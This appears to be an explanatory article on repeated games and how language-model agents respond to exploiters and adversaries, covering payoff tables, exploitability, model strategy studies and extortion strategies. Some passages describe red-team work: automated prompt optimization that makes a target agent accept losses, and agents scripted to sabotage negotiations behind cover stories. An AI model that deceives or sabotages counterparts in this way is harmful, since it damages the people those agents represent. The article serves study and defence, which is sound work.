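# How language-model agents adapt to adversarial counterparts in mixed-motive interactions

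## Repeated games, partial conflict and what it means to exploit an agent

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, a system trained to predict text, decides what to do next, such as which message to send, which offer to accept or which tool to run. People and companies use these agents to act for them, and the other party is increasingly an agent working for somebody else. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) cites contract discussions and automated supplier negotiations as early uses. When a counterpart (any other agent in the interaction, friendly or hostile) keeps attacking an agent or taking advantage of it, the agent may or may not change its strategy. The change may or may not protect it, and the agent may give up a good deal of useful cooperation in the process.

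Researchers disagree about how language-model agents adapt to adversarial counterparts. In some experiments, models retaliate against a partner that cheats them, but in others they lose money to any counterpart that looks for a weakness. To fix this, some researchers would retrain the models, while others would change the rules under which agents interact.

Nearly all of these encounters are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' goals partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller, for example, both gain from a sale but want different prices. Two-player poker is instead zero-sum, because every chip one player wins comes from the other. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does so. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the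 AI industry, in which many crawlers, each gathering training data for its owner, overloaded small code-hosting sites with traffic.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma has two players and two moves. Each player chooses, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (benefit the pair at some cost to itself) or to defect (take the selfish option). The conventional payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 points:

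| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Player A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is A's dominant move because it gives A more points whatever B does. The same is true for B, so two players who reason correctly get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

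The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the dilemma with a trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, but both are better off if they swap than if they both keep their caps. Any trade in which one side could take the goods without paying has this structure. According to the same entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

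If the same two players will meet again, defecting now can leave the defector worse off later, because the other player can respond. Treating a counterpart according to how it has treated you is called direct reciprocity. It can make cooperation worthwhile even for a purely selfish player, provided that future rounds are likely enough and valuable enough. With these payoffs, steady cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, while taking turns exploiting each other would average only 2.5.

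If both players know that a game lasts ten rounds, a selfish player defects in round ten because nobody can punish it afterwards. Since cooperating in round nine can't prevent that defection, a selfish player defects in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Language models mostly do not play this way. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of every game, while GPT-5 defected only in the last round.

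### Six strategies over ten rounds

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for choosing each move based on what has happened so far. Six strategies appear very often in research on language models. The table gives each rule and its result against always-defect over ten rounds, using the payoffs above.

| Strategy | Rule | Its own score | Always-defect's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Cooperate whatever happens | 0 | 50 |
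| Always-defect | Defect whatever happens | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the counterpart's last move | 9 | 14 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but let a defection pass one time in three | 6 on average | 26 on average |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the counterpart defects once, then defect for good | 9 | 14 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, switch if it earned 1 or 0 | 5 | 30 |

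The forgiving strategies look worse here, and against a pure defector they are. Their case rests on mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players sometimes press the wrong button, one slip sets off a long chain of alternating revenge, and over a long game their average falls to 2.25 points a round, which is what two coin-flippers would get. Grim trigger suffers more, since a single slip ends cooperation for good. Generosity repairs the damage, and the figure of one in three comes from asking how much of it is safe. A counterpart that defects once and then goes back to cooperating earns 5 points and then, on average, a third of 3. That makes 6, exactly what two rounds of mutual cooperation would have paid. With any more forgiveness, occasional cheating turns a profit. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 25 per cent for these payoffs, but the formula it quotes gives one third.)

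In the first row, always-defect scores 5 points against always-cooperate in each of ten rounds and finishes with 50. In the third, it scores 5 against tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Tit-for-tat scores 0 and then 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 9. If a cooperator had played in place of always-defect, both sides would have finished with 30.

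Whether tit-for-tat did well depends on whether we mean outscoring its counterpart, resisting exploitation or earning a high score overall, which people often confuse. It lost the match to always-defect, 9 to 14, and can never do better than draw, because it never defects more often than its counterpart. But it resisted exploitation, since the counterpart earned less than half of the 30 points it would have earned by cooperating. Neither result determines tit-for-tat's overall score, which depends on how many partners it can reach 30 with. No opponent can outscore always-defect or exploit it, yet it earns only 10 points against its own copy and 14 against tit-for-tat. A test that recorded only how little an agent loses to attackers would therefore rank always-defect first, even though nobody would want it to negotiate for them.

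### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited specialists to submit programs for a computer tournament. The fourteen entries and a program that moved at random each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points per pairing. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 63 programs and an uncertain number of rounds, and tit-for-tat won again. He credited its success to four properties: it was nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving, and clear enough for others to work out.

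Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, counted wins instead of points in the score table of the first tournament and found that tit-for-tat had none. The program with the most wins, twelve, had finished eleventh on points, with an average of 328. Across all the entries, the two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1.

They also took every possible way of dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, while the program that had originally come second won 30 per cent. When only the eight nice programs played each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication of Axelrod's setup, held for the twentieth anniversary of his book.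 Even so, the eight nice entries took the top eight places in the original tournament and won 99.7 per cent of the regrouped ones. Being nice and able to retaliate seems to work fairly well, but these results don't seem to support calling any one rule the best, because a strategy's score depends on the background population, the set of counterparts it plays against.

### Putting a number on exploitability

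"Easy to exploit" needs a definition before anyone can measure it. Write *s* for the strategy of the agent under test, *t* for a strategy the counterpart might use, and *U*(*t*, *s*) for what the counterpart then earns. Then

exploitability of *s* = (the largest *U*(*t*, *s*) over all *t*) − *B*

where *B* is a stated baseline. The strategy *t* that reaches the maximum is the best response to *s*. In words, exploitability is how much more a counterpart can earn by tailoring its play to the agent's weaknesses than it earns at the baseline.

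An agent's exploitability score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Over exactly ten rounds, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. This earns 27 plus 5, or 32 points. Against a baseline of mutual cooperation, which earns 30 points, tit-for-tat has an exploitability of 2 and always-cooperate has an exploitability of 20. The equilibrium payoff is only 10 points, because backward induction leads to mutual defection in every round. Against that baseline, tit-for-tat has an exploitability of 22, because the score now includes the ordinary gains from cooperation.

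This ambiguity does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because whatever the counterpart gains the agent must lose, so the equilibrium payoff is a natural baseline. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the standard definition of exploitability as the opponent's best-response payoff minus its equilibrium payoff. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) applied this measure to current models in matching pennies, a game where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so an opponent can exploit any predictable habit. Foster used half of each model's replies to pick the opponent's best fixed move and the other half to measure what that move earned. Even when the models had a random-number tool, the opponent gained about 4 to 14 per cent over its equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8 27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash,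 Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

For bargaining, where equilibrium payoffs are often hard to determine, *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different baseline, the attacker's profit before its prompt was optimized. In one of the paper's games, two agents split 100 points and each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 points of profit to share. Against the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker initially made 20.5, about an even split. After an automated search for better attack prompts, it made 65. Since the two profits must sum to 40, the target was accepting a loss of 25 when it could have walked away with zero.

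All such exploitability figures for language models are lower bounds. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain that nobody can compute the true best response in large games such as two-player no-limit poker, which has roughly 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Researchers instead have to train an attacker and measure how well it does. A counterpart that can type anything has a set of options that is even harder to search. If a search finds no exploit, a better search still might. Timbers and colleagues also point out that a strong chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play and a program that always resigns both have the maximum exploitability. It therefore helps to know how much effort the exploit took to find.

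### Exploiters and adversaries

At these payoffs, a counterpart that always cooperates with win-stay-lose-shift earns 30 points in ten rounds. One that always defects also earns 30, because its payoff alternates between 5 and 1. Win-stay-lose-shift earns 30 points against the cooperator but only 5 against the defector.

An exploiter seeks its own gain at the agent's expense, while an adversary aims to harm the agent or to prevent agreement. The two differ when harming the agent would not increase the counterpart's own gain, because only an adversary then has a reason to do it. Game theory has mostly studied selfish players, but *Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) reviews a smaller literature on malicious players, who benefit when others or the whole system do badly. That literature includes the "price of malice", which measures how much worse a group of selfish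 agents does once malicious ones join.

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) included both greedy and adversarial agents in negotiations among six language-model agents over a project such as an airport. The greedy agent tried to maximise its own score but still wanted a deal. The adversarial agent did best if the talks collapsed, because its payoff for no deal was above 100, the highest score any deal could give. It also had instructions to isolate another party by pushing for terms that party would oppose.

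Refusing to deal deprives an exploiter of its profit and may make it behave better next time, but the same refusal achieves an adversary's aim. Retaliation can still limit the damage (against always-defect, tit-for-tat saves 9 points and always-cooperate saves none), but it cannot make an adversary behave better, because the adversary does not want the gains from a deal.

Agents in a negotiation find it hard to tell a saboteur from an honest party driving a hard bargain, because their refusals look alike. Sarker and colleagues ran negotiations among five agents in which a deal needed four votes and one agent secretly wanted no deal. That agent could not block a deal alone, so it had to turn at least one other agent against it, using a plausible cover story to hide its aim.

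### Three routes of adaptation

Adaptation means a change of strategy caused by a counterpart's behaviour, and it carries risk. *StratFormer* (2026) describes the trade-off in two-player zero-sum games such as poker, where equilibrium play is safe but wins less than it could against a weak opponent. Tuning play to one opponent wins more, but makes the player exploitable if its model of that opponent is wrong.

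Apart from chance, a language model's reply depends on the text it is given and on its weights, the numbers set by training. An agent can therefore adapt within a conversation because the text grows. When Pal and colleagues asked a model for its next move, the prompt included both sides' moves from the previous round, which is enough information to play tit-for-tat. The weights stay the same, so the adaptation ends when the conversation does.

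Stored memory carries some information across that gap. The agent writes notes, scores or lessons to a file, and the software around the model puts them into a later prompt. Dynamic Cheatsheet, one of the systems that *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes, updates its memory this way between tasks while the model stays fixed. The stored memory can contain very little. In the negotiations of Sarker and colleagues, no transcript carried over from one game to the next, but each agent kept one trust score between 0 and 1 for every counterpart. Such a score can warn an agent about a counterpart but doesn't record which trick that counterpart used.

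The remaining route is to change the weights through further training. Piche and colleagues trained a small set of parameters added to open models over many games, until the agents played tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The change lasts and applies to every copy that uses the new weights, but it requires a developer, a training run and a supply of suitable opponents.

An agent with no stored memory and unchanged weights meets each counterpart as if for the first time. If it receives the same opening message as in an earlier interaction, its possible replies are as likely as they were then, even if that interaction went badly. An attacker, however, can keep a record of what worked, and Foster points out that experience against one agent could help the attacker against others that run on the same model.

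Tit-for-tat limits exploitation only if it remembers earlier rounds. Over ten consecutive rounds, always-defect scores 14 points against it. If those rounds are split into ten separate meetings and tit-for-tat's record is wiped after each, it cooperates every time. Always-defect then scores 50 and tit-for-tat scores 0, the same result as for always-cooperate.

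## The case that language models already respond to exploitation

Language models have probably been trained on a good deal of text about tit-for-tat. On the optimistic view, this is enough for them to reciprocate once the prompt shows a counterpart's past moves, so developers don't need to teach them to retaliate. There is fairly strong evidence that models with no special training in games stop cooperating soon after a counterpart cheats them. It is less clear whether this protects them, and some of the retaliation lowers their own payoffs.

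### Grudges and forgiveness in earlier models

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games, with the neutral labels F and J for the two moves. One scripted opponent defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and changing the labels, the order of the options or the currency made no difference.

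In case GPT-4 had missed the pattern, the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. Always defecting maximizes a player's own score against an opponent that never retaliates, so GPT-4 lost no points by it here, though it would have lost many against tit-for-tat. When the prompt instead mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round three.

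Some other models of that period were too forgiving instead. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were unusually forgiving as long as the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. Llama 3 was closer to the selfish optimum, because a random opponent does not respond to the other player's moves and so cooperating with it brings nothing in return.

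Fontana and colleagues also varied how much of the game's history Llama 2 could see. According to Pal and colleagues, who review this experiment, Llama 2 with the full history began cooperating unconditionally after about round 50 against an opponent that always defected, even though more history should have made that opponent easier to recognise. All of these models are long out of date, but the result is a reason not to assume that a longer record always helps.

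### Five decisions, fifty times each

Watching a model play one opponent reveals little about how it would treat another, so Pal and colleagues tried to extract each model's whole strategy. A strategy that depends only on the previous round, called a memory-one strategy, consists of one decision for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers asked each model for each of these five decisions 50 times. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, labelled the moves L and R, and did not mention dilemmas or cooperation. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated for each decision.

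| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the counterpart defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay-lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay-lose-shift |
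| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver, the one strategy here that is new, defects only in the round after its counterpart alone has defected, and otherwise cooperates.

After a round in which only the counterpart defected, four of the five models never cooperated. Llama 3.3 cooperated about a quarter of the time, but stopped once the prompt gave a probability that the game would end after each round. Pal and colleagues asked the five models a total of 1,000 times, across four ending probabilities, what they would do after such a betrayal, and the models chose to defect every time. The settings made the models' answers nearly deterministic, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent decisions would be, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that these models passively accept abuse.

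Most of the models also adjusted to whether they would play the same counterpart again. In a single game with no further contact, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected 50 times out of 50 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42 times. Llama 3.3 cooperated all 50 times, which lets its counterpart get 5 points by defecting.

The models differed more in what it takes for them to resume cooperating after a counterpart defects. If the counterpart defects once and then cooperates while the model is punishing it, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 return to cooperation, and GPT-5 does so about half the time. GPT-4o plays grim trigger and never does. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always keeps defecting as long as the counterpart cooperates.

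### Partners, rivals and the price of forgiving

Pal and colleagues define two types of strategy. A *partner* cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more against it than that copy does. With these payoffs, no opponent can average more than 3 points a round against a partner, so its exploitability is zero when measured from a baseline of mutual cooperation. A *rival* never earns less than its opponent. Always-defect is a rival but not a partner. Grim trigger is both in a game that never ends, because the one round in which it earns less than its opponent doesn't affect its long-run average.

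All five models had partner strategies in the endless game, but when the game had a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were still partner strategies.

Forgiver shows why such a small change matters. Against always-defect, it cooperates in the first round and the defector earns 5. In the second round Forgiver retaliates, so both defect and the defector earns 1. Forgiver cooperates after mutual defection, so the defector earns 5 again in the third. The defector's payoffs alternate between 5 and 1 until the game ends.

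Let *d* be the chance that another round follows. Weighting each round by the chance that play reaches it, the defector's average is

(5 + *d* + 5*d*<sup>2</sup> + *d*<sup>3</sup> + …) / (1 + *d* + *d*<sup>2</sup> + *d*<sup>3</sup> + …) = (5 + *d*) / (1 + *d*)

At *d* = 1 the formula gives exactly 3, the same as for mutual cooperation, so a selfish opponent has no reason to prefer defection. At *d* = 0.99 it gives 5.99/1.99, or about 3.01. The result is above 3 for every *d* below 1, because the 5 always comes before the 1 and the game may end in between. Forgiver therefore stops being an equilibrium once the game has any chance of ending. In a game with an expected length of 100 rounds, the defector gains only about one extra point in total. With an even chance of stopping after each round, the defector's average rises to 3.67.

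Forgiver loses much more than the defector gains. It averages *d*/(1 + *d*), about half a point a round, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation. Being a partner limits how much an opponent can gain by misbehaving, but not how much the partner can lose. That limit is enough against an exploiter that cares only about its own score and has a slight reason to behave. But an adversary that wants to do harm can make Forgiver lose about 2.5 points a round without lowering its own score.

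Part of the problem is that Forgiver uses only the previous round, so it can't distinguish a habitual defector from a player who defected once. Pal and colleagues repeated their questions with the last two rounds in the prompt, which helped Claude Sonnet 4 considerably. Its answers imply that, against always-defect, it would repeatedly cooperate once and then defect twice. The defector would then earn 5, 1 and 1, an average of 2.33, and would do better by cooperating. Llama 3.3 became easier to exploit. Its answers imply that it would cooperate twice for every defection, so the defector would earn 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.67.

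### Whether the models adjust to the stakes

A sensible player becomes less trusting when a game is likely to end soon. Pal and colleagues tested ending probabilities of 1, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. GPT-5 adjusted roughly as theory predicts. After it alone had defected, it returned to cooperation 43 times out of 50 at 1 per cent and 9 times out of 50 at 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro also opened more cautiously as the probability rose. It cooperated in 49 of 50 first rounds at 1 per cent and in either 10 or 23 at 50 per cent (two of the paper's tables give different figures).

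Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver throughout. When the game had a 50 per cent chance of ending after each round, all of a million randomly generated memory-one opponents earned more against Forgiver than Forgiver earned against itself. Llama 3.3 didn't adjust either, but it did well partly by luck, because the strategy it had settled on, grim trigger, remains an equilibrium in all four cases. A defector averages 5 − 4*d* against grim trigger, where *d* is the chance of another round, and this exceeds the 3 earned by mutual cooperation only if *d* is below one half.

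The researchers then raised the reward for defecting. Each player received 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating against a defector, 10 + *x* for defecting against a cooperator, and *x* for mutual defection. As *x* rose from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round cooperation fell from 46 to 5 and GPT-5 became steadily less forgiving, while Claude Sonnet 4 again kept to Forgiver. Against Forgiver, a player that always defects receives 10 + *x* and *x* in turn, an average of 5 + *x*. This exceeds the 10 from mutual cooperation once *x* passes 5, which is where Claude Sonnet 4's strategy stopped being a partner in the endless game.

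Prompt wording mattered more than any of these numbers. Adding one sentence that told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible made all five defect, apart from a few first moves. The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" had the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and nearly the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, even though the original prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points.

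The friendly sentences are more worrying for an agent facing exploiters. The next table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated immediately after a round in which only its counterpart had defected.

| What the added sentence asked for | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| A high score without exploiting anyone | 50 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 4 |
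| A high score with some regard for the other agent | 0 | 40 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention to fairness | 0 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Behaving like a saint | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An instruction not to exploit others made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperate unconditionally, so a counterpart could take 5 points from them in every round. Unlike a request to be a saint, which arguably asks for unconditional cooperation, this instruction does not, and a decent company might well give it to its agent. The models still had the ability to retaliate, but the instruction suppressed it.

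Pal and colleagues also entered the inferred strategies in round-robin tournaments, and Claude Sonnet 4 won 12 of the 15 in which each strategy also played its own copy. They conclude that Forgiver does well among language models, which is true, but the other entrants were nearly as cooperative. In the tournament based on the original questions, almost every entrant cooperated almost all the time, so the top two totals were both 14.98 out of a possible 15 and Forgiver's weakness against always-defect was hardly tested.

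More recent work suggests that some of this niceness isn't reciprocity. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers four newer models from three providers and reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told open models that their partner would change between rounds. This removes the chance to reward or punish a particular partner, so a pure reciprocator would have little reason to cooperate. Several of the models still cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for people in comparable experiments.

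### A tournament against 240 strategies

Pal and colleagues' questions described hypothetical rounds. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had models play full games against 240 classical strategies, made up of entries to Axelrod's tournaments and their descendants. The models saw every earlier round. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, and the researchers ran every pairing 20 times.

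The models did about as well as the best classical strategies, and sometimes better. They were nice, quick to retaliate and fairly generous. They tended to settle into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies and shifted towards defection against frequent defectors. The optimistic view predicts this behaviour, and the opponents here were far more varied than in most such tests. The evidence would be stronger if the paper named the models. The researchers also count wins, which are not the same as points, since tit-for-tat can score well without beating its opponents. The models collected wins more slowly against adaptive classical strategies, which the researchers take as a hint of exploitable patterns.

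In a further experiment, the opponent changed strategy mid-game. When a cooperative opponent began defecting, the models' cooperation rate immediately fell by about 20 percentage points, then slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues describe the recovery as a return to a balanced response. But if the opponent was still defecting, the models should not have become more cooperative again. Llama 2 behaved similarly against an opponent that always defected.

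*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* also compares a model with ten human participants, but its abstract and introduction contradict each other. According to the abstract, which is repeated on Microsoft's web page for the paper, the models adapt to a switch at least as well as people. According to the introduction, they adapt more slowly. The results table supports the abstract. After a switch, the model took 3.7 rounds (±0.6) to recover and the humans took 5.4 (±1.1).

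The model adapted faster by the paper's own numbers, but there are reasons to doubt them. The text says humans cooperated more after the switch, while the table gives cooperation rates of 62.3 per cent for humans and 66.8 per cent for the model. The payoffs also look wrong. A player earns at most 3 points in a round where it cooperates and at most 5 where it defects, so one that cooperates 66.8 per cent of the time can't average more than 3.66. The table gives the model 4.01. The payoffs and cooperation rates may cover different rounds. With ten participants and these unexplained figures, the experiment is weak evidence for any claim about whether humans or models adapt better.

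### A proof that learning agents approach best responses

Experiments can only cover the opponents their designers thought to include. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) offers a general argument about agents that work out a counterpart's strategy and plan against it.

Such an agent starts with a list of strategies the counterpart might be following and a probability for each. After every round it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so strategies that predicted the counterpart's moves become more probable. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays the best response to it over the rest of the game. Kang uses a random draw because language models produce answers by sampling and do not reliably pick the option with the highest expected payoff.

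An agent that draws a single guess loses some payoff while it is unsure. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would disagree. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, the chance of disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. As evidence accumulates, the draws agree more often and the loss shrinks towards zero.

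According to the theorem, if every player learns in this way, play will with probability one eventually come within any chosen margin, however small, of an approximate Nash equilibrium and stay within it for the rest of the game. A narrower result in the same paper matters more for exploitation because it needs only one such learner. If the counterpart's strategy is on the agent's list and play eventually reveals it, the agent's plans come arbitrarily close to best responses.

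Kang needs several assumptions to get there:

- The game must not belong to a class in which learning and optimising cannot coexist. This rules out games such as rock-paper-scissors, but the prisoner's dilemma qualifies.
- The agent must not have given zero probability to anything that actually happens, a condition called a grain of truth.
- The list must be finite and must contain the counterpart's true strategy.
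- Play must eventually separate the true strategy from the others, except for those that would make no difference to the agent's payoff from then on.

Even then, an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so two agents could satisfy the theorem and earn 1 point a round forever.

Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against copies of itself in five games of at least 200 rounds. The model used one of three methods. It chose a move directly, predicted the other player's next move before choosing, or followed the full procedure, in which it named the other player's likely strategy and a simulation picked the reply. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and encouraged the model to expect it from the other player. Between rounds 190 and 200, agents using the full procedure followed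 the cooperative path at least 99.5 per cent of the time in every game. Agents using the two simpler methods never did. When agents also had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, the rate for the full procedure fell to between 73 and 79 per cent.

This result only partly supports the view that ordinary models already cope with exploitation. The model planned successfully with extra software around it but failed without it. No opponent in these experiments was trying to exploit anyone.

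### An opponent that changes in order to mislead

Kang partly answers the objection that a clever adversary will change its behaviour before anyone can learn its strategy. A strategy here is a whole rule, so "cooperate for 50 rounds, then defect" counts as one fixed strategy even though the behaviour changes. An opponent that learns as it plays also has a fixed strategy, as long as the way it learns was fixed at the start. The proof covers any such rule on the agent's list, including deceptive ones.

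However, the guarantee does not limit how long learning takes. For the first 50 rounds, a counterpart planning a betrayal behaves exactly like one playing tit-for-tat with a cooperative partner, so the agent learns the difference only when the betrayal comes. If every round has the same stakes, the agent may suffer only one bad round. In business, a counterpart can behave well on small orders and cheat on the largest one, and the agent may have no later rounds in which to use what it learned.

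The list of candidate strategies is a more serious weakness. Suppose it contains eight deterministic strategies and the adversary knows them all. In each round, every remaining strategy predicts either cooperation or defection, and the adversary makes whichever move fewer of them predict. This eliminates at least half of the remaining strategies each time, so after four rounds none are left and Bayes' rule has nothing to update. The adversary may not profit from playing this way, but the proof's guarantee no longer applies to the agent. Adding a candidate that moves at random would allow updating to continue, but the adversary's real strategy would still not be on the list.

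The argument also does not apply to an adversary whose owner rewrites its rule midway in response to something outside the game. In practice, it does not apply to the kind of attacker that Wang and colleagues built, which improved its prompts between negotiations, if the target's probabilities return to their starting values before each one.

Finally, an agent can play a best response and still do badly. Suppose a counterpart is committed to taking 90 of 100 available points or walking away. An agent that infers this correctly will accept 10, because 10 is better than nothing. An agent with a reputation for refusing such offers might never receive one. Kang's result concerns how well an agent replies to the strategy it faces, but a counterpart that can predict the reply can choose a strategy that exploits it.

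## The case that language models remain easy to exploit

Researchers who think that language models remain easy to exploit can make their case with counterparts that learn nothing during the interaction, such as a rule made of five probabilities, a table of a model's past choices, or a restaurant's description of itself. If models lose to these, a counterpart that adapts should do at least as well, since it could always use the same fixed strategy.

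The evidence that language models remain easy to exploit is strongest for games in which an agent has to be unpredictable. It is weaker for repeated dilemmas, where some apparent exploitation may be in the victim's own interest.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Theorists long assumed that no simple rule could force an unfair division of the gains in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a whole family of such rules. They called them zero-determinant strategies, because the proof makes a certain determinant equal zero. A player using one fixes a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. In the extortionate version, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the relation is

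extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (victim's average − 1)

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is a multiple that the extortioner chooses. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three points above mutual defection for every point that the victim gains.

The rule depends only on the previous round. The next table shows a version with a multiple of 3. The third column gives the expected change from the extortioner's last move to its next one, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

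| Last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Expected change | Extortioner's gain above 1, minus three times the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4/13 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | −13/13 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/13 | 7/13 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 |

In every row, the last column is 13 times the expected change. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, which gives the relation above with χ = 3, however the victim plays.

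The victim still decides how much there is to divide. If it always cooperates, the extortioner ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. The victim then averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 points, and the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73. The same calculation for other strategies gives these long-run averages:

| Victim's strategy | Victim's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
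| Always-cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Forgiver | 1.58 | 2.73 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| Tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always-defect | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat does badly because its long-run average score always equals its opponent's, and under the relation the two scores can be equal only when both are 1. An agent that retaliates strictly therefore gives up nearly half of what it could have earned. Always-cooperate earns the most of any strategy, although it would earn nothing against always-defect.

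Neither a longer memory nor simple learning helps the victim. Press and Dyson prove that for any strategy using more history than the extortioner remembers, some strategy using no more than the extortioner's memory gets the same result. They also simulated a victim that kept making small changes to its strategy in whatever direction raised its own score, against an extortioner with a multiple of 5. In all ten runs shown, the victim ended up cooperating fully and scored about 1.59 points, while the extortioner scored about 3.94.

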